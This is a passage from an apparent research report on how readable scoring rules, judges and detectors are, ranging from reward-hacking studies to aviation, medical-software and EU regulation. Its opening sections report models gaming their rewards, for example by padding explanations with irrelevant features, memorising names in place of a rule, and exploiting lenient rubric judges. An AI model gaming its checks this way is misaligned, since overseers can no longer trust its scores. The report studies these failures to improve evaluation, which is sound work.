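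To test whether the checker caused the behaviour, the team trained one copy of a model with the original checker and another with a checker that renamed the trains before applying the model's rule. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The gap between the model's reward and its real performance kept growing with the original checker and stayed close to zero with the renaming one.

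Both checkers are deterministic programs that people can read. Readability did not prevent the gaming, but it made the repair simple once the researchers understood the problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such faults before training by running a verifier on many generated answers and checking which wrong ones it accepts.

Software tests have similar gaps. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. But models don't necessarily exploit such gaps. In another study, incomplete tests inflated the reward during training but had almost no effect on accuracy under stricter tests.

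### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

Training with a rubric can go wrong because of the criteria or the judge that applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines these causes separately. The team trained a model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models not used in the training then checked the results.

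Every 25 steps, the team examined the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The table shows the point-weighted share of these criteria that all three reference models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

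By the end, most of the new progress that the weak judge credited was false. Its mistakes were of three kinds, all about equally common: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, giving credit for something the answer only implied, and matching the general topic instead of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

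Using a better judge did not correct the rubrics themselves. The three reference models compared answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

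The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving out undesirable content. A model could therefore gain points by adding material and lose very little if some of it was false. The evidence is a correlation, and the team ran each training set-up only once. If this explanation is right, a developer could reduce the problem by giving more weight to errors and omissions that matter, which is easier to do by editing a written rubric than by changing a reward model's weights.

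### A task with an exact answer key

In these studies, the researchers often measured quality with another language model, which may have faults too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can calculate the true score. A short list of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as which tool the agent wants to use. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The model being trained has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it.

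The true score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that names exactly those three features scores 1. One that also names five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1), or about 0.55. Researchers often use a simpler "sufficiency" rule, which tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. Both explanations get full marks under that rule.

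The team trained the same model with the exact score and with several faulty rewards. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact formula, with an LLM judge reading the explanation | 0.865 |
| Exact formula, with one of the allow-or-block rules missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
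| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Random errors in 15% of feature readings | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Sufficiency rule | 0.667 and 0.639 |

In the first run with the sufficiency rule, the final score under the rule was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. With the reward for a correct decision, nearly every explanation earned full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

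The model hacked a hand-written rule and did not hack an LLM judge, but the judge only identified which features an explanation named. A readable formula then calculated the score and penalised padding. The design therefore resembles the rules over learned concepts described earlier, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's reasoning. Its success in one run also doesn't show that a judge scoring whole answers would be equally safe.

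Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these patterns before training. They wrote explanations with known true scores and measured how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency rule did so 20.8% of the time, and the correct-decision reward 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. They also recorded whether each reward tended to score explanations too high or too low. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, rewards that scored too high did more damage because the model could easily exploit them.

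In the original experiment, the sufficiency rule lowered the true score by an average of 0.218 compared with exact training. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of those runs it was too small to distinguish from chance. All the models were small, and all the tasks involved the same kind of rules.

### Keeping the rule secret

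If an open rule is easier to game, a company might try to hide it. Hiding it gives little protection against a model in training, which can learn from millions of rewards what the checker accepts, even without access to the checker's code.

People outside the company have fewer chances to learn, and researchers have studied their behaviour under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person may then change their own details at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to classify people correctly according to their original details.

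For example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes that originally had more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. Families will buy up to 39 books to get in, for 1.95, but not 40, which would cost 2.

- If the school announces a cut-off of 101 books, families with 62 to 100 books buy enough to reach it, and the school wrongly admits them all.
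- If it announces a cut-off of 140, a family with 101 books buys 39 more and gets in. A family with 100 books would need 40 more, so it buys none.

The higher cut-off produces the right decision for every family, even though everyone knows the rule. But qualified families with fewer than 140 books have to buy some they don't need, and whoever sets the cut-off has to know roughly how much gaming costs.

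Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the decision-maker designs a rule to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. Suppose the school uses the cut-off of 140, and families guess from their friends' results that it is 130. Families with 101 to 129 books buy only enough to reach 130, and families with 130 to 139 buy none because they think they already meet the cut-off. The school therefore rejects every qualified family that started with fewer than 140 books, although the guess was off by only 10.

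They call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is secret − error rate when it is public

Keeping the rule secret always increases the error rate if secrecy changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the public rule gets wrong. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 5% of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

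Ghalme and colleagues also simulated the effect with data on 20,222 loans. Keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Secrecy most hurt creditworthy people who had few contacts to learn from.

Hiding a rule can also improve accuracy. If the school used the simple cut-off of 101 and families guessed 91, those with fewer than 91 books would stop buying at 91, and the school would correctly reject them. The case for disclosing a rule is therefore strongest when its designer has already accounted for gaming.

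Other work has found more cases where secrecy backfires. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that a decision-maker may do better by fully revealing a rule than by hiding it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) considered the case where people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each past rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case, or tenfold when γ is 0.9. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) discusses options between secrecy and full disclosure, including partly random rules and rules that the decision-maker reveals gradually, but notes that random decisions about people may be legally problematic.

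These results apply only partly to AI safety. In the loan and school examples, secrecy does harm mainly because qualified people need to know what to change. Most harmless users of a chatbot don't need to change anything to get past a misuse filter, so hiding its details harms them less. A developer submitting an agent for a safety evaluation is more like a loan applicant. If the points rule for log tampering is secret, an honest developer may not know that the agent's final report should mention any changes to logs. Secrecy also tends not to last because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

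## Does reading a rule lead people to its faults?

Defenders of readable rules accept the risk of gaming because they expect auditors to read the rules too, and to find errors before the errors do much harm. Reading a rule might help an auditor predict where it will go wrong. It might also help a reviewer who is looking at a single case, such as a flagged transcript, notice that the verdict is mistaken.

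### The pneumonia model

The standard example of a successful audit is the pneumonia case mentioned earlier, in which researchers discovered that asthma looked protective because patients with asthma received extra care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern.

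The researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they decided against using the networks because they didn't know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women received extra care, as asthma patients did, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective too.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It had 56 terms, 46 for single facts about a patient and ten for pairs of facts, and people could view each term as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason, and the 1990s team had noticed neither. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led Caruana's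 team to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all normal readings as 0.

The team could spot these problems because it knew roughly what each graph should look like. Other oddities were harder to interpret. Predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, and the team could only guess whether the causes were retirement, different treatment of the very old, or chance. We also can't tell from the study how many faults the readers missed, since nobody had a complete list.

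In the 1990s, people learned about a probable fault in the networks by reading a different model trained on the same data. A company that prefers an activation probe could do the same by fitting a short points rule to the labelled transcripts used to train the probe, then looking for conditions whose points have the wrong sign. If asking for permission made an agent look more guilty, the company would know to check its labels. This method would not reveal faults that only the probe had learned.

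### The Forensic Statistical Tool

Defence lawyers in New York spent years trying to read the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which the city's crime laboratory used from 2011 in about 1,350 cases. FST estimates whether a defendant's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. It calculates

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the defendant contributed / probability of the DNA results if the defendant did not

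at each of 15 places in the genome, then multiplies the 15 ratios. In one case about two guns, U.S. v. Johnson, the result was 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

The laboratory called the code proprietary, and state judges would not order its release. Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, recounts that a colleague then built a program to perform the same calculations, with help from college interns. On the laboratory's test data, the new program often agreed with FST but sometimes didn't, and the team couldn't find a mistake in its own code. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled in the Johnson case that FST's code was relevant and admissible, at least for a pretrial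 hearing on expert evidence. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, could then read the code but not discuss it publicly. Caproni lifted that restriction in October 2017, after ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code.

Adams had found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. At each of the 15 places, it added up the frequencies of the DNA variants in the sample, and if the total reached 97% in any of four reference populations, it dropped that place from the calculation. Suppose 14 places together give a ratio of 30, and the last gives 0.2, which favours the defendant. Their product is 6, which the laboratory describes as "limited" support for the prosecution. Without the last place, the ratio is 30, or "moderate" support.

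Reading the function showed that it could discard evidence helpful to a defendant, but not how often it did. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of them (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. Five of these 28,000 comparisons changed from correctly clearing someone to wrongly implicating them, and four changed the other way. The researchers found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants, and the laboratory continued to defend FST.

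The lawyers suspected an error before anyone outside the laboratory had read the code, because their own program gave different answers. The code review gave them a specific cause to take to court. It also showed that the laboratory had changed its program after validating it and had not told the state commission that approved it.

### Apartment prices

Adams and Caruana's team were experts searching for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether ordinary people catch a model's mistakes while using it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and nearly everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model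 differed:

- The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.
- People saw either its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, or only its prediction.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After 10 practice apartments, people with a model worked through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, so the model's large weight for bathrooms made its predictions much too high.

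People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, although following the model exactly would have made their estimates more accurate on average. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. On the one with two bathrooms, they also made worse estimates, and people with no model made the best ones.

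The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, closer to typical American ones. The results were much the same.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well people corrected the model on the unusual apartments. The team also measured how much people relied on the model:

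weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million gives the model a weight of 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box.

The team suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout of the apartments. To test this, they showed half of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't. There was no significant difference among participants who got the warning.

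The participants were amateurs using one kind of model for one task, and the team cautions that experts or other tasks might give different results. The experiment's design also suggests that reading a rule can help people find its faults. The researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they had seen the high weight it gave to bathrooms. With a black box, they would have had to search for such cases.

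Reading a rule may therefore help an auditor predict its mistakes, but showing it to a reviewer makes a mistake harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first and hiding the model's details until someone wants them. A company could do this with its log-tampering rule by having reviewers read each transcript before they see the points.

### Later experiments

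Few researchers check whether people understand their models. Suh, Smith and colleagues identified 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 128 included a study with people (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Recent work on rule systems also lacks such studies. Spanioli and David say their circuits reveal shortcuts in the data, but they haven't tested whether practitioners understand the circuits better than the largest weights of an ordinary probe. Dhole and colleagues did not test how well people understand their scoring programs either, and they warn that more expressive programs may be harder to inspect.

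Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a readable additive model that predicted hourly bike rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, including one that showed demand rising in strong wind. After practice with feedback, participants' estimates were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked where the model's large errors lay, they picked the right range of values only about 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Participants may have corrected many predictions through common sense about cycling, without working out what was wrong with the model. Everyone saw the curves, so we can't tell whether the curves helped. A chatbot that answered questions about the model was no more useful than a page of written answers.

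People can also learn to predict a model without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 of the participants who saw fully correct explanations could predict at least 80% of a model's outputs, but only 12 of the 23 could correctly state the rule behind those outputs.

The largest of the recent studies is more encouraging. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept-bottleneck models with 705 people, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. The model was wrong about two of each person's ten items. When it was wrong about an email, people who saw its six concepts, such as "time pressure", were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. Showing the concepts did not significantly help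 people in this way with birds, and it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task.

Another group could change the concepts and see how the verdict changed. They corrected only 22% of the wrongly detected concepts in emails and 33% of those in bird photographs. About a third of the group never changed a concept.

### How much can people read?

All these models were small. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to limit mental effort. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates had the largest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but both experiments gave the same result.

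Auditors have more time, but they too find long rules harder to check. The log-tampering table has only 16 combinations of inputs, while a rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million. In a points rule, each condition adds the same points regardless of the others, so an auditor can consider them one at a time. An auditor may not be able to do this with a set of if-then rules, because the rules can overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that well-known toolkits produce rule sets with defects such as redundant conditions and overlapping rules that give conflicting verdicts.

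Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Two of these patients had a predicted risk of about 93% but shared none of their top six terms. This method explains individual predictions well, but a fault in a rarely important term will stay hidden until someone examines a patient it affects.

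A committee of judging programs raises a similar problem. A small committee is readable in the sense that a patient auditor could follow one verdict through all its programs, which number 8 to 21 in the committees described earlier. Predicting its behaviour is much harder, because a fault in one program changes the verdict only when the vote is close or other programs share the fault. Reading can find local mistakes, such as the function by Claude Sonnet whose parts didn't add up to its stated maximum, but the auditor has to run the committee on many cases to learn how often such mistakes affect verdicts. Few people would read the nearly 9,000 lines of code that Opus wrote to grade search results.

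The researchers told the coding agent which biases to look for, so the removal of some of them from such programs doesn't show whether a reader would have found them without being told.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read 9,000 lines in minutes, but older models were poor reviewers in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025). GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time about whether short programs worked, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 63.9% of the time.

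*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated earlier work in which language models rejected many correct programs when they had to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. With the original scoring, its models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, against an average of 60.7% in the earlier work. Some of those labels were wrong, and correcting them lowered the figure to 5.9%. When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, their fixes passed its tests 93.1% of the time. Other language models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the defect the study had planted.

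The labels were wrong because the code that was supposed to check the programs never called the benchmark's assertions, the statements that test whether a program's output is right. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) reports a similar mistake in its own scoring code, which defined a checking function but never called it. Some of its scripts also counted a program as fully correct if it passed more than half of its tests, and a program could pass by returning an object that compared as equal to anything. The team found these faults only after its first analysis and had to drop the models it had trained with the faulty reward.

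Both pieces of scoring code were ordinary, readable programs. Someone who read only the checking function might have found nothing wrong with it. Running the code on one deliberately wrong answer would probably have exposed the missing call.

Language models also find faults in published benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit 168 benchmarks. The agents found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions and wrong reference answers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that automated audits found many defects in two benchmarks that people had already reviewed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a language model reviewed 100 mathematics questions along with their answer keys and some sample answers. It identified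 invalid questions with a precision of 98%, but precision does not measure how many it missed.

These results may not fully apply to scoring rules for harmful behaviour. A planted bug makes a program fail at a task that everyone agrees on, whereas a rule can run exactly as written and still score the wrong thing.

### Faults that are not in the code

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described this kind of fault in a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score where patients automatically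 qualified for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with health records. The weights alone would probably have looked reasonable, because past costs predict future costs. A reader who knew the target was cost could have questioned it, but would have needed the records to learn how much harm it did.

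The log-tampering rule could have a similar fault. If a company fitted the rule's points only to incidents that staff noticed, agents that hid their tampering well would count as honest in the training data. The finished table could still look sensible.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that seeing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It is not sufficient because even experts can miss faults in code, and because the code alone doesn't prove that the organisation used that version or show what data went into it. For example, the laboratory changed FST after New York's commission had approved it.

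Kroll and colleagues think disclosure is unnecessary for some purposes because an organisation can prove certain facts about a rule while keeping it secret. The organisation first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that is calculated from the rule and can't later be matched to a different one. For each decision, it then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the verdict came from the committed rule without seeing that rule. A company could prove in this way that it applied the same log-tampering rule to every developer's agent, but not that the rule was a good one.

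## What transparency is required of automated components in safety-critical evaluation

A proof that a company applied the same rule to every case shows that its scores are consistent. A regulator may also require that the rule be readable, that its maker measure and document how well it performs, or that someone else be able to reproduce its scores.

A scoring rule can meet one of these demands and fail the others. The points rule for log tampering is readable even if nobody has measured how many cases it misses. An LLM judge may have good test results, but once the provider retires the model version it runs on, nobody can reproduce its scores.

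### From written rules to a table of numbers

Large passenger and cargo aircraft throughout the world carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, now in its second generation, TCAS II). It tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. People wrote its logic by hand, and Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the main steps:

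1. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both the time and the distance are small, it works out where a climb or a descent would take the aircraft, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds.
3. It picks the direction that leaves more room, then the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough.

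These steps are easy to follow, but the complete logic has many more rules to allow for sensor errors, varied pilot responses and encounters with several aircraft at once. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reported that engineers had built up the logic over many years and that the justification for some rules had been lost. An auditor could read what such a rule did but not why it was there, which makes the rule risky to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the logic as difficult to modify.

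The logic was also designed on the assumption that pilots would follow its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided. Reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the logic didn't allow it. Engineers later added a fix for that specific situation.

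False alarms were a more frequent problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than 80% of TCAS II alerts occur when the aircraft are intentionally and safely separated. Aviation authorities also planned to let aircraft fly closer together, which would have produced more alerts.

The replacement, ACAS X, gets its decisions from a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and put a cost on each bad outcome. A near-collision has a very high cost, while an alert has a low one, as does reversing an earlier instruction. For every situation s, the computer then finds the instruction a (which may be none) with the lowest expected cost:

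J(s) = minimum over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the instruction, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to situation s′ one moment later, and J(s′) is the expected cost from then on. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a near-collision has a cost of 1,000 and an instruction has a cost of 1. If silence leaves a 0.3% chance of a near-collision and "climb" leaves 0.05%, the expected cost is 3 for silence and 1.5 for "climb", so the table entry is "climb". If silence leaves only a 0.1% chance, its expected cost is 1, and the system stays silent.

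The full calculation covers up to 10 million situations. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes, which the aircraft consults once a second. The table is too large for anyone to read usefully, but people can examine and dispute the penalties and assumptions behind it. A pilot who finds the alerts too frequent can argue for a higher penalty per alert. Published documents don't always explain how the table was produced. A design description of the version for unmanned aircraft, listed by GlobalSpec, covers the algorithms that use the tables but not how the developers optimised the tables.

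### Checking logic that nobody wrote

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X in simulation before it flew. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS alerts. Near-collisions are too rare for such recordings to give a reliable estimate of risk, so the team also generated encounters from a statistical model of American airspace. They simulated particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, sometimes adding mistakes by pilots or controllers. They also ran stress tests with unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve.

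Experts examined individual encounters and asked for changes, and the team repeated the whole process over six rounds. The team also drew charts of small parts of the logic. One chart, for a simplified version, showed that the system delayed its alert when the two aircraft were at nearly the same height, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay made sense because waiting a moment often shows which aircraft will end up higher and avoids an instruction the system would later have to reverse.

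In these simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. (The paper also gives a safety improvement of 54%, which looks like a slip. The share of collision risk that remained fell from 0.0896 with TCAS to 0.0480 with ACAS X, and the second figure is 54% of the first.) The results varied by type of encounter:

| Encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
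|---|---|---|
| Planned vertical separation of 500 feet | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned vertical separation of 1,000 feet | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the engineers had left them out of the model used to calculate the table. The optimisation could account only for situations in that model, and the tests exposed the gap. Testing went on for years, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) mentions millions of simulated near misses.

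In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which instructions keep two aircraft apart, given certain assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared their results with the table in the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where its instruction conflicted with their theorem. This kind of check is possible because a few numbers, such as relative height and speed, are enough to describe an encounter.

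A company testing a misuse filter can copy the replays and the stress tests, but it has no equivalent of the airspace model, because nobody knows the statistical distribution of next year's harmful requests. People sending those requests may also try to fool the filter, which the other aircraft doesn't do in a collision-avoidance test.

### Tools that check other software

Aviation has separate requirements for tools that engineers use on the ground, such as programs that test flight software. The main standard is DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to replace or shorten a required step and don't verify its output in some other way. The amount of evidence they need depends on what an undetected error in the tool could do and how dangerous a failure of the flight software would be. There are five levels, from TQL-1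 (the strictest) to TQL-5:

| What an undetected tool error could do | If a failure of the flight software could be catastrophic | If it would be minor |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also rely on the tool to skip other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the tool replaces only the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

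At TQL-5, engineers write down what they need the tool to do and test that it does so in the setting where they use it, without needing to see its code. At TQL-1, the tool's maker needs almost as much evidence as for the most critical flight software. Reviewers examine the tool's design and source code, and tests must show that each condition in the code can affect the decision it belongs to.

A similar classification would separate graders that AI developers now often treat alike. A judge that gives rewards in training resembles a tool that can put errors into flight software, because its mistakes change the model. The verifier that came to accept answers with no mathematical content did this kind of damage. A judge that looks for cheating in test runs can only fail to catch it. That judge would need no qualification if people read every transcript anyway, but its misses matter more if the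 company skips human review because of a clean result.

No LLM judge could pass the strictest level as it stands, because reviewers can't trace the model's weights to written requirements. Some might pass at TQL-5, the least strict. The 1992 aviation software standard would have ruled out many even at that level, because it let engineers qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

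### Whether a doctor can review the basis

In the United States, the legal status of some medical software depends on whether its users can check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information about patients or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

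The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but not binding. The consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the version of 29 January. To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give professionals:

- the purpose of the software and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
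- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

These FDA recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA lists artificial intelligence among the methods a developer might describe, so a learned detector isn't automatically excluded. It says that seeing how the logic applied to the particular patient will help a professional, but it doesn't ask for a calculation they could repeat by hand. It also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. This fits the finding that people who saw all eight weights of an apartment-price model were the worst at predicting its output.

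Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device. Even a short points score would fail if the decision were urgent. The FDA also warns that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

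Software that fails the test remains a device under FDA oversight, and its maker may have to show that it is safe and effective. Developers can either let the user check the recommendation or answer to a regulator for the product's performance. Like the urgent medical program, a filter that blocks a chatbot's answer in a fraction of a second leaves no time for anyone to review its decision first. A readable rule therefore helps auditors and people who appeal, but it can't replace evidence of how often the filter is wrong.

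### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, including programs that grade students' exams and many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. A program that grades an AI model's answers in a safety test generally isn't classed as high-risk, although the model may affect far more people than an exam does.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, its known risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can help explain its output, how well it works for particular groups of people, and how the organisations using it can collect and interpret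 its logs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must withstand errors and attacks as far as possible, including inputs designed to make a model err and tampering with its training data. Both attacks matter for safety filters. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy. A provider of an exam grader could declare that the grader agrees with examiners on 90% of essays, and whether that is good enough would depend on the grader's purpose and the state of the art.

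Neither article requires a readable rule. Regulators can ask for a system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other ways of checking, such as tests and documents.

The requirements were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys a year later. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

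Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods and document their adversarial testing. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they scored each evaluation and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. An official could rescore those samples by hand, but five are too few to estimate an error rate.

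The regimes put the weight on different demands:

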